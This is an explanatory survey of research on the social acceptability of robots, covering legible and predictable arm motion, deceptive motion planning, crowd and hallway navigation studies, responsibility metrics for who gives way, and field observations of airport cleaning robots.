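# Social acceptability as a validation target for robots and AI assistants

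## Legible and predictable motion

A machine's acceptability is whether the people affected by its behaviour judge that behaviour fit to go on around them. Those people include bystanders, who neither use nor operate the machine. Acceptance is whether people in fact use the machine or put up with it, whatever they think of it. Task correctness is whether the machine achieved the result its user asked for. An engineer could treat acceptability as part of task correctness or as a separate criterion.

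How a robot moves is one of the things people react to. A robot arm can reach a cup by many paths that satisfy the task specification equally well but look quite different to a person watching. An observer who does not know which cup the robot is reaching for has to infer it from the movement. An observer who does know expects the arm to move in a certain way and notices if it doesn't. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) drew together work from 2013 and defined a measurable property for each situation, legibility for the first and predictability for the second. Much of the later research on readable robot motion either uses or challenges these definitions.

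### Two inferences in opposite directions

Motion is legible if an observer who has seen only the beginning of it can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Predictable motion is legible when only one goal could explain the movement, but earlier roboticists tended to assume it was always legible. If two cups stand side by side, the expected paths to them are nearly the same for much of the reach, so predictable motion doesn't show early on which cup the robot will pick up. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting, which people do carefully when someone else has to read the page but scrawl out of habit in a diary, where a friend would expect the scrawl.

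A planner can only use these definitions if it has a model of what observers expect. Dragan and Srinivasa borrow one from developmental psychology, the principle of rational action, on which people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. A cost function, written C, puts a number on "efficiently", with lower numbers for paths that the observer considers more efficient. The length of the path is a simple choice. The predictability of a whole path ξ is then

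$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

so the score lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks exponentially as the cost rises.

Legibility takes more work, because the planner has to imitate an observer reasoning from the visible part of the path to a goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, leads to

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G)$$

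Here S is the start, Q is the robot's present position and G is one of the candidate goals. V_G(Q) stands for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. P(G) is the prior, meaning how likely the observer thought G before anything moved, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of getting to G by way of the path taken so far with the cost of going there directly. If the path so far would be a silly way of getting to the left cup, the left cup becomes less probable. (Strictly, the observer should consider every path the robot might still take. That sum is hard to compute, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the single best remaining path stand in for it.)

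The legibility of the whole path is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal G* over the time T that the movement lasts:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \int_0^T w(t)\, P(G^* \mid \text{path up to time } t)\, dt$$

The weights w(t) add up to 1 over the whole movement and are larger early on, for example in proportion to the time remaining, T − t. An observer can tell the goal of any path by the end, so the weights emphasize how soon the observer could tell.

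A small example shows how the two scores can diverge. The robot starts at (0, 0), with possible goals at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). Its true goal is the one on the right, the observer initially considers both goals equally likely, and cost is path length. Both goals are equally far from the start, and the distance already covered is the same for either goal, so everything in the formula cancels except the remaining distance. When the robot reaches (0.25, 1) on the straight path, the right-hand goal is 3.09 away and the left-hand goal is 3.25 away. The observer therefore gives the right-hand goal a probability of exp(−3.09) / (exp(−3.09) + exp(−3.25)), or about 0.54. A second path swings out through (1, 1) and (1.25, 2) before coming back to the same goal.

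| Path | Probability of true goal at height 1 | Probability of true goal at height 2 | Length | Legibility at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.54 | 0.61 | 4.12 | 0.58 |
| Bent to the right | 0.65 | 0.73 | 4.46 | 0.64 |

The detour is about 8% longer than the straight path, and its predictability score is about 71% of the straight path's. But the observer is better informed at height 1 on the detour than at height 2 on the straight path. These figures depend on scale. If every distance is ten times as large, the true goal already has a probability of 0.83 at the first point on the straight path, which fits Dragan and Srinivasa's remark that short reaches need more exaggeration than long ones.

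Their planner finds such detours by itself. It starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it in small steps that raise the legibility score, which bends the path away from the wrong goal. Animators call this exaggeration and count it among their basic principles. In her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan stresses that nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate.

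### What observers made of it

To test whether people actually reason this way, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants watched videos of three characters reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a simulated point robot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human whose head was cropped out so that gaze could not reveal the goal. Each character had one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

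Different participants judged predictability and legibility. Those judging predictability knew the goal. They imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Each did this for both paths of a single character. Those judging legibility each saw one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew which object was the character's goal. They earned something only if they guessed correctly, and earned more for guessing earlier.

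The predictable paths matched expectations better by an average of 0.8 points. The legible paths had a mean score of 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and an expected 2.5 for guessing at random moments. Both differences are statistically significant but small, with the choice of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in each measure (η² = .02).

The average result also did not hold for every character. The legible paths did better for all three, but the predictable path matched people's expectations better only for the point robot and the human. (The p-value printed for the human is 0.28, which would not support this, but it is probably a typo for 0.028.) For HERB, people found the exaggerated path at least as expected as the direct one. Their drawings show why, because some drew a straight line and others drew something like the legible curve.

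Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five new people, none with a technical background, how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One expected the hand to come round from the right because it was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected an approach from the right, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. The other two expected a grasp from above and a push against the neighbouring object. The planner's cost function therefore matched none of their expectations, and no single replacement would have matched them all. This makes it hard to certify a robot's motion as "what people expect". A movement that seems ordinary to one bystander can seem strange to another, and Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have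 to adapt to the particular observer.

### How far to exaggerate

On its own, the legibility planner has no limit on how far it exaggerates a path. In the formula for P(G | path so far), the cost of the path already travelled appears in the numerator for every goal, so it cancels. A wide detour to the right makes the left-hand goal less probable, and the formula does not penalize the detour's inefficiency. For two goals, with squared speed as the cost, Dragan and Srinivasa show that the planner can always gain a little more legibility by swinging out further, so the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

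The model leaves out the possibility that an observer decides the robot is broken or is going for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore add a limit, C[ξ] ≤ β, so that the planner improves legibility only among paths whose cost is at most β. They call this set of paths a "trust region" because they no longer trust the model of the observer outside it.

A later study to find a sensible limit, β, recruited 320 people and kept 297 usable responses. Each person watched the point robot follow one of seven paths, either the fully predictable one or one with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. The size of the limit clearly affected legibility this time (η² = .2, compared with .02 in the earlier study). Every path with β of 20 or more was more legible than the predictable path, and the mean score was highest at β = 40.

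Dragan and Srinivasa had expected legibility to fall again beyond the best value, but it did not fall significantly. Judging by the distribution of answers, this may be because people shown a path with a very loose limit either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, so the measure missed whatever happened in the middle. In a follow-up with 90 people, they showed everyone the first half of a path and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Confidence and success were both higher at β = 40 than for the predictable path or at β = 320. At β = 320, people were also much more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither goal. The case for a trust region rests mainly on this smaller follow-up, in which the robot was a dot on a screen. The value of 40 does not carry over to another robot with a different cost function.

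### Working next to the robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested robot motion in a shared task instead of asking people to guess from a video. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected matching ingredients from coloured bins, so the sooner they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start. Each participant did the task once with each of three kinds of motion. Legible and predictable motion came from the planners just described. "Functional" motion came from a standard planner that searches through random arm positions until it finds a collision-free route to the goal. All three took the same time to reach the cup.

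The test case was the third order, when the cups stood far from the robot and close together. Dragan and colleagues timed participants from the robot's first movement until they named or reached for the right colour. Legible motion was 33% faster than predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with it. Functional motion was by far the slowest, but this result reflects a bad case rather than a typical one, because the researchers generated several functional paths and picked the least legible to see what happens when such a planner misleads people by accident.

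The advantage of legible motion was smaller by the end of the task. Total time was lower with legible motion for 15 of the 18 participants, but the average difference from predictable motion was not significant (p = .27). Video recordings showed that some people guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion. Its ratings tended to be slightly higher than those for predictable motion, but the differences were not significant, and people felt equally safe with both. Functional motion was rated lowest on every scale. People mainly complained that it was hard to coordinate with, and few seemed frightened. Some described the robot as searching or playing, and one said that it had "tricked" them.

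When people are asked whether a robot moved as they expected, their answers may partly reflect whether the motion helped them, which complicates measuring predictability this way. Participants who found the legible motion easy to work with also rated it as the motion they would have expected, and the two sets of ratings correlated at .91. Some even called the direct path inefficient. But when Dragan and colleagues showed the videos to 16 people online who had no cup to guess, they chose the predictable path as the expected one about 70% of the time. The need to coordinate seems to have influenced what the original participants remembered expecting.

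The study also bears on whether being acceptable to people nearby is separate from doing the task correctly. If the robot's task is to fetch the cup, legible motion adds nothing to correctness and makes the path longer. But if the task is to fill the tea order with a partner, the robot does it worse when its path keeps the partner waiting, so a proper description of the task seems to include legibility to the partner. A customer at the next table isn't working on the order, so letting them know which cup is next doesn't help fill it. The experiment included no such bystanders.

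### The same mathematics used to mislead

G* in the legibility formula does not have to be the robot's real goal. If it is a decoy, the planner will produce motion that leads observers to infer the wrong goal quickly and confidently. In the example above, when the robot first swings left through (−1, 1) and (−1.25, 2), the observer assigns the true goal a probability of about 0.35 and then 0.27. A path straight up the middle keeps that probability at exactly 0.5 until the robot turns.

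Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, define illegibility by replacing P(G*) with 1 − P(G*) in the weighted average, so that legibility and illegibility add to 1. They also summarize three kinds of deceptive motion from Dragan's later work. Exaggerating motion is legible motion towards a decoy, switching motion aims at a randomly chosen goal at each step, and ambiguous motion keeps all the goals equally probable. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) shows how these look on a simulated mobile robot. In the switching version, the robot wavers from side to side between two targets as it advances, and in the ambiguous version it stays equally far from both and turns late.

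In the user studies of *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), two newer planners deceived people more effectively than Dragan's method. Dragan's paths revealed the true goal after about a quarter of the way, whereas the newer planners kept people guessing wrongly up to the halfway point. The better of the two produced wrong guesses twice as often as Dragan's method and ten times as often as the baseline.

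Yammanuru and colleagues also plan motion for several observers at once. They give each observer a weight between −1 and 1, depending on whether the robot should inform or mislead that observer, and count only the stretch of path that the observer can see. A single movement can then be clear to a colleague and misleading to an opponent. They have military operations and games in mind, but the point also applies in ordinary settings. Legibility describes what an observer comes to believe, and a person the robot has misled may feel at ease until its arm turns, so bystanders' contentment is poor evidence that the robot has kept them informed.

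### Learned policies that can be steered

Dragan's planners computed each path from an explicit cost function. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 builds instead on diffusion policies. A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next movements. A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into a plausible movement step by step, and an additional input can steer those steps towards a particular style.

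*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy with an adjustable legibility setting, from −1 for the most ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable, to 1 for the most legible. The method generates many curved paths to the same goal and ranks them by how strongly each early position indicates the true goal. It then trains one model to draw a path for any setting and another to turn that path into arm movements. In simulated reaching tasks, the robot always reached its goal. At the highest setting, it matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier system that can only maximize legibility. On a score for keeping clear of the wrong object, the two systems scored 3.88 and 3.85 for one target in the three-dimensional task, against 3.05 for an unsteered policy. The setting treats predictability as the midpoint of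 a legibility scale, but Dragan and Srinivasa had defined the two by different inferences, so using a single scale is convenient but loses some of the meaning.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically chooses between legible and efficient motion based on the scene. It draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another candidate object falls inside, the system steers towards legible motion, and otherwise towards the efficient path. The underlying policy stays frozen, and two small add-on networks steer it, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth.

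The score combines distance from the wrong object with path efficiency, giving more weight to distance when the objects are close together and to efficiency when they are far apart. In ambiguous scenes, the switching policy scored 0.58 for an arm and 0.59 for a wheeled robot, just behind Legibility Diffuser at 0.61 and 0.62. In clear scenes, it scored 0.74 and 0.76, far ahead of Legibility Diffuser at 0.43 and 0.32. All the policies reached the right goal more than 98% of the time, so task success alone would not have distinguished them. However, the combined score rewards roughly the rule that the switching policy follows, so the policy's good results are not very surprising.

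Neither paper tested its motions on human observers, though Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran theirs on a real arm. Both rely on proxy measures, which are easy to compute and stand in for what a person would infer. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) had already given reason to doubt such measures in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. They filmed an arm following eight hand-made paths, froze each film at several points and had 640 people guess the target. They compared the guesses with ten published legibility scores. The correlations were around 0.5 in magnitude, and some had the wrong sign because those scores penalised long paths.

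Dragan's score did about as well as the rest in that comparison. In a simulated scene that 102 people saw from three camera angles, the score correlated negatively with their guesses. The scene had only two paths, so the negative correlation may not generalize. People's guesses also changed with the camera angle, which is harder to dismiss. Dragan's formula uses positions in the room, so it gives a path the same score wherever the observer stands. This is a problem for a robot in a shared space, where bystanders will not all stand at the best viewpoint.

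Clutter also makes a robot's goal harder to guess. Dragan and Srinivasa had noticed that with three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because bending either way suggests a neighbour. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) put 40 people in front of real two-armed Baxter robots with either five evenly spaced objects or twenty crowded ones. They compared their own planner with one built on the score that had done best overall in Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison. People guessed the robot's goal well with five objects, and the two planners did equally well. Guesses were significantly worse for both planners with twenty objects, although the new planner helped somewhat. When asked what would help, many participants suggested smoother movements, and many of those also suggested straight lines.

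### Legible help, and people who correct the robot

Two recent studies tested newer questions about legibility with people, and both complicate the idea that clearer motion is better. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) considers motion that shows which side a robot intends to pass on in a corridor. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies legibility to a robot arm that a person steers with a game controller while the robot guesses which object they want and helps. The system is meant for people with motor impairments, and the arm's motion should show the user which object the robot thinks they want. At every moment, the planner favours movements that would be much more probable if the user wanted the inferred object than if they wanted the most confusable alternative. A weight, λ, sets how much this matters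 compared with getting closer to the object.

In a simulation with 20 participants, Liu and colleagues paused the action halfway and asked which object the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance between two objects. With λ at 5 and at 10, they were right 96% and 99% of the time. Across the same three conditions, ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 3.90 to 6.70 to 8.35 out of 10. Ratings of how well people had collaborated with it rose from 4.25 to 7.00, then barely changed, at 6.95. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred the milder one, although it was slightly less clear. This is about the most direct sign in these studies that a robot can become more legible without becoming more acceptable.

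In a test with a real robot arm and 15 participants, legible assistance cut the effort people put into the controls by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They note that legible, assertive help could then make the robot's mistaken belief more noticeable and harder for the user to ignore.

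Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied how people notice a robot's errors. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm that had to put coloured shapes into matching holes, over 64 trials, and could redirect it by hand whenever they saw fit. A competent robot headed for the right hole in 75% of trials, and an incompetent one in 25%. The arm moved legibly, predictably or in a way that hid its goal. Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to bring earlier corrections and better judgement about when a correction was necessary, but found no evidence of either.

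People's responses depended on how well the robot had performed so far. They failed to correct 11% of the incompetent robot's coming mistakes but only 3% of the competent robot's. They also interfered in 10% of the trials the competent robot would have got right, against 2% for the incompetent one. When the motion was legible or predictable, they stepped in earlier with the competent robot, but Wang and colleagues report no such difference for motion that hid the goal. The researchers attribute these results to people holding a capable robot to a high standard and giving a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. If so, people react differently to the same movement depending on what the robot did in the previous twenty trials, and a score computed from the path alone cannot capture that. However, each condition had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of legible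 motion.

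## Passing people in corridors and public spaces

Someone walking down a corridor towards a robot usually knows which end it is heading for, because it is facing that way, but not whether it will keep left, keep right or stay in the middle. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis work through this case in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. If the candidate goals are the two ends of the corridor, predictable motion is already legible. A planner that maximizes this kind of legibility can therefore send the robot down the centre line, straight at an oncoming pedestrian, and still score very well.

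Pedestrians also differ from the people who watched Dragan's robot arm in that they are moving. The robot's actions change where they walk, which changes what the robot should do next, and planners that ignore this can fail badly.

### The freezing robot problem

A conventional planner first predicts where each person will walk, then looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. The predictions become less certain further into the future. In the simplest model, people keep a constant velocity apart from random disturbances, which add uncertainty about their positions at every step. In a busy room, the areas where people might be in a few seconds soon cover the floor. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or takes a pointless detour, even though a usable path normally exists. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem.

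Trautman argues that even perfect prediction of each individual would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder can fill a passage. A planner that treats their paths as fixed has to stop or go around them, although they would have stepped apart to let the robot through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while avoiding people. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and the planner could not represent that.

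Trautman's alternative predicts everyone's path at once, including the robot's. It multiplies the separate predictions together and adds a term for interaction:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\, e^{-|f_i(\tau)-f_j(\tau)|/2h^2}\right)\prod_i p(f_i \mid z)$$

Here f_i is the path of agent i, f_R is the robot's path, z is the observations so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two agents would be in the same place at time τ, the term in brackets shrinks to 1 − α, which makes that combination of paths improbable when α is close to 1. If they are far apart, the term is almost 1 and has little effect. The constant h sets how close two agents can get before the term drops noticeably. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path and recalculates. Since every path can bend, the best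 combination may have a pedestrian shifting slightly to one side and the robot to the other.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot navigation in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Diners barely noticed the first version, so the researchers made it as bulky as a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They completed 488 runs out of about 800 attempts.

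The best version of the planner also predicted which food counter each diner was heading for. At densities near one person per square metre, it did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner, which only responds to what is nearby at each moment, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot throughout, and Trautman and colleagues think this probably influenced the crowd.

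Similar failures can happen with only one pedestrian. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes an imagined encounter in which a robot and a person approach a doorway from opposite sides, with just enough room for both. If the robot predicts the person's path before planning its own, it predicts that they will walk straight through the middle, so it dodges out of the way. If it predicts both paths together but assumes that the person's willingness to deviate stays fixed, it predicts that they will rush through the gap and plans an equally aggressive move. The two pass smoothly only when the model lets that willingness change as they get closer. The paper calls this an anecdotal case study, and no real pedestrian took part, but it explains how one false assumption could make a robot either timid or pushy.

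These planners work because people will give way to a robot. But a planner can correctly predict that people will give way and still make them do so more than they should have to.

### Five ways down a hallway

To find out what a robot should signal, Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers. Forty-five people played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put coloured stickers on an easel at each end. A slim wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2, always travelled in the opposite direction, so every trip meant a head-on encounter. Each person did the task with five controllers in varying order:

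- **Destination-based legibility** made clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- **Fixed passing-side legibility** signalled left or right, chosen at random beforehand.
- **Adaptive passing-side legibility** estimated which side the person was likely to take and signalled the other.
- **Social Momentum**, an existing method, exaggerated whichever passing side was already emerging from the two agents' movements.
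- **No legibility** only avoided collisions and made progress towards the end.

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their discomfort on nine-point scales. Goyal and colleagues later added two measures from the recorded paths. The first is how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance, defined as at least 0.8 metres. The second is how much of the collision avoidance the robot did.

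| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Clearance settled (seconds before closest point) | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed passing side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination-based | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Destination-based legibility ranked last on every measure in the table. People complained that the robot "ignored my location", and they changed speed and direction most abruptly around it. Their average acceleration, a proxy for how much the robot disturbed their walking, was significantly lower with all three passing-side controllers than with destination-based legibility or a robot that signalled nothing. The discomfort results are less clear. Adaptive passing-side control caused significantly less discomfort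 than the fixed and destination-based versions, but not significantly less than a robot that signalled nothing.

People also reported in the questionnaire whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going. Their answers did not differ significantly between controllers. This is a problem for a study of legibility, because the item is a standard measure of it. But a robot in a hallway is obviously going to the other end, so the item probably didn't cover what people needed to know, which was the side the robot would pass on. The recorded paths suggest that people recognized that side earlier when the robot signalled it.

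The fixed passing-side controller signalled a side without regard to what the person was doing. People walked more smoothly and settled the encounter almost a second earlier with it than with the controller that had no legibility, yet they gave the two exactly the same competence rating. Ratings rose only when the robot also adapted to the person. One participant said that the fixed version "didn't adapt to my walking style". Clear signals seem to have been enough to improve coordination, but not to improve people's opinion of the robot. Both adaptive controllers combined clear signals with adaptation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the ratings.

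A second study repeated the task with 45 new people who listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. It compared Social Momentum, adaptive passing-side legibility and no legibility. This time the ratings did not differ significantly between controllers, but people's movements did. People accelerated significantly less around Social Momentum than around the robot with no legibility, and they settled their clearance 2.35 seconds before the closest point instead of 0.81 seconds. Distracted people may therefore benefit from clearer motion without noticing it enough to report it. However, when Goyal and colleagues tested directly whether distraction changed the controllers' effects on ratings or movement, they found no evidence that it did. The gap between what people did and what they reported is therefore only suggestive, and it may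 come partly from distracted people giving every robot similar ratings.

Both groups were young, with average ages of 22 and 24, and the first was recruited through university mailing lists. The robot never went faster than 0.33 metres per second, about a third of the participants' walking speed. An older person meeting a faster robot might care more about which way it would turn.

### Who gave way?

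People are so good at avoiding each other that they can make a bad robot look competent. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple simulation. A robot and a simulated human start 20 metres apart, and each has to reach the other's starting point. Each either cooperates by steering aside early or continues at constant velocity. Wenzel and Probst scored the four resulting encounters on ten commonly used measures and two of their own.

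Their new measures start from a prediction. At each moment, d is how close the centres of the two agents would come if both kept their current velocity, and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. The conflict potential is

$$CP(t) = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d(t)}{r_1+r_2}\right)$$

It is 1 on a direct collision course and 0 if the agents would just miss each other. Conflict intensity adds this up over the encounter:

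$$I = \int CP(t)\,dt$$

An early swerve therefore produces a lower intensity than a late one, even if the agents end up passing at the same distance. Responsibility is the part of the initial conflict that one agent removed by changing its own velocity:

$$R = \frac{1}{CP_0}\int \left[CP_{\text{unchanged}}(t)-CP(t)\right]dt$$

CP₀ is the conflict potential at the start, and CP_unchanged is what it would have been at each step if that agent had kept its previous velocity. Suppose both agents have a radius of 0.5 metres and are heading straight for each other. If the human turns so that their centres would pass 0.25 metres apart, the conflict potential drops from 1 to 0.75 and the human's share of the responsibility is 0.25. If the human keeps turning until their centres would pass a metre apart, that share rises to 1.

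| Who gives way | Robot's average speed | Robot's maximum jerk | Clearance | Collision index | Minimum time to collision | Conflict intensity | Responsibility (robot, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10.26 | 0, 0 |
| Human only | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.18 | 0.03 | 3.63 | 4.91 | 0, 1 |
| Robot only | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.03 | 3.63 | 4.91 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.54 | 0.0 | 4.79 | 3.89 | 0.5, 0.5 |

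The robot that never yields does almost as well as the cooperative one as long as the human gets out of its way. It is slightly faster and its motion is perfectly smooth (jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes). Its clearance is a little smaller, but Wenzel and Probst note that none of the usual thresholds would have flagged its behaviour as critical. The measures based on distance and prediction are also identical whether the human or the robot did all the work, because they describe the pair and not either member of it. Conflict intensity has the same limitation. Only responsibility tells the two encounters apart. (The paper's text accidentally swaps the responsibility scores for these two cases, but its table has them the right way round.)

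The simulated humans were unusually obliging, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people compensate for a bad planner. The hallway study gives some idea, since the robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding even with Social Momentum, and only 9% with destination-based legibility. Some of that imbalance may come from the robot's low speed, since a fast walker can change the predicted distance more by turning than a slow robot can.

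A follow-up, *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025), points to the same effect of speed. In its simulation, a robot overtook a walker at twice her speed. When both used the same avoidance rules, the robot's share of the responsibility was 64% and the walker's was 35%. The paper also corrects the original measure, which treats two people heading towards each other from 100 metres away as already in full conflict. The new version gives a conflict more weight as the moment of closest approach nears, starting 12 seconds beforehand. It also adds a score called engagement for how much an agent's own actions make a conflict worse, for example by turning into someone's path.

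Probst and colleagues warn against treating responsibility as a measure of good behaviour. In a head-on encounter, an agent that does nothing to avoid the other seems inconsiderate. But a walker who does nothing while a robot overtakes her has done nothing wrong, since she can't be expected to see it coming from behind. If she has to jump aside to avoid being run over, the formula assigns her 100% of the responsibility, even though the robot's behaviour is completely unacceptable. The formula measures who resolved the conflict. Judging whether that was fair takes some knowledge of what people in that position owe each other.

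### Which side, and how early

A robot's planner can be programmed to follow social norms such as keeping right, but people do not always apply the rules for pedestrians to machines. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada using sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a mall or airport. Respondents clearly preferred to pass another person on the right, but had no significant preference between sides when a single pedestrian met the cart. With groups of pedestrians, they tended to apply the rules of the road. When everyone was walking the same way, many wanted the cart on the left of the corridor, because faster vehicles overtake on the left.

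Golchoubian and colleagues asked half of the respondents to imagine being pedestrians and the other half to imagine riding in the cart. When the cart was stuck behind someone, most of the pedestrians said they would move aside. Several said they would feel anxious with it behind them or might get hit. The passengers mostly thought the cart should wait, and 11 of them wrote that it shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. An engineer watching real pedestrians step aside could easily mistake their nervousness for courtesy. The answers are only guesses about how people would feel, though, because respondents were judging from a sketch, which gives little sense of the cart's size or speed.

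A robot can follow the local norm and still leave people unsure about the robot. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) tested a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Japan, where people keep to the left. Forty-two employees of Woven by Toyota, the company developing the robot, walked through a mock hallway. In one condition, the robot began in the centre and moved to the left when the person was 8 metres away. In the other three, it was already on the left and kept its speed, slowed down or stopped when it came within 1.2 metres of the person.

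Participants rated the early lane change significantly safer and smoother than all three alternatives. They also found it significantly more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but not than stopping. Every version used the correct side, so that norm alone can't explain the preference. Several participants said they felt reassured when the robot visibly recognized them. In a pilot with ten people, some felt uneasy about a robot that stayed at the side throughout, because it might suddenly change course. The early lane change may also have been preferred because it left people more room, since the robot ran 45 centimetres from the wall after changing lanes, compared with 65 centimetres in the other conditions.

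The timing of the robot's lane change also mattered. In the pilot, people found 6 metres uncomfortably close, and some found 10 metres confusing. The preferred version did not get people through the hallway any faster, so measuring walking time would not have shown its advantage. At blind corners, where the robot couldn't see people early enough, Shiba and colleagues found no clear favourite. Some participants preferred a robot that carried on and let them walk around it.

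Goyal and colleagues' hallway experiment, in Michigan, is another reason not to equate acceptability with keeping to the correct side. Across all the controllers, pairs passed on the same side in 69% of encounters, so there was clearly a convention. Pairs followed it most often with destination-based legibility (81%) and no legibility (76%), where the human effectively chose the side. The fixed controller ignored the convention but still produced better coordination than either.

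### Cleaning robots in an airport

In laboratory hallway studies, one robot meets one person who has agreed to take part. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two commercial cleaning robots among passengers at a major European airport. From six hours of video, they picked out 40 notable episodes and transcribed 22 short clips to study the movements moment by moment. They chose clips that highlighted problems for designers, so the study describes how encounters go wrong but does not estimate how often.

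In one clip, a robot stops directly in the path of a couple and a mother with her child, although it would have been out of their way if it had kept going. They stop too, and for a few seconds nobody can tell whether the robot is letting them pass or is stuck. When they start to walk around it, it sets off again into the mother's new path, and she has to pull her child along to get by. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier work on self-driving cars. Stopping may look cautious to an engineer, but it can create a new obstacle for the people nearby, who can't tell what the robot will do next.

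Other clips involve norms that have little to do with left and right. In one, a robot drives at a gap between the first two people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stops, turns its wheel back and forth, and finally goes around the queue, making a third person step aside. In another, a robot passes back and forth about a metre from the doors of a busy toilet. A couple have to snatch up their bags as it drives between them and their luggage, and it eventually stops in front of the entrance. At a gate, a robot is cleaning an empty patch of floor when a plane begins to unload, and it gets stuck in the crowd until a supervisor drives it away. If people are treated only as obstacles, a queue looks much like a loose group of strangers, and a quiet gate looks much like one about to fill with passengers.

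The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short and people usually walked around them. Brown and colleagues report that the airport staff considered the robots a success and that the machines saved cleaners time. But cleaners also had to position, watch and rescue them, and sometimes cleaned the same floor again. Earlier field studies of delivery robots found bystanders doing similar unpaid work, including passers-by in Tallinn who freed robots stuck in the snow. Tolerating a robot, or even helping it, is evidence of acceptance, but people who do so may still think it shouldn't be cleaning there at that moment. Brown and colleagues expect the small frustrations to add up as robots become more common, and cities in the United States have already reported traffic jams involving delivery robots.

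## Comfort and the feeling of safety

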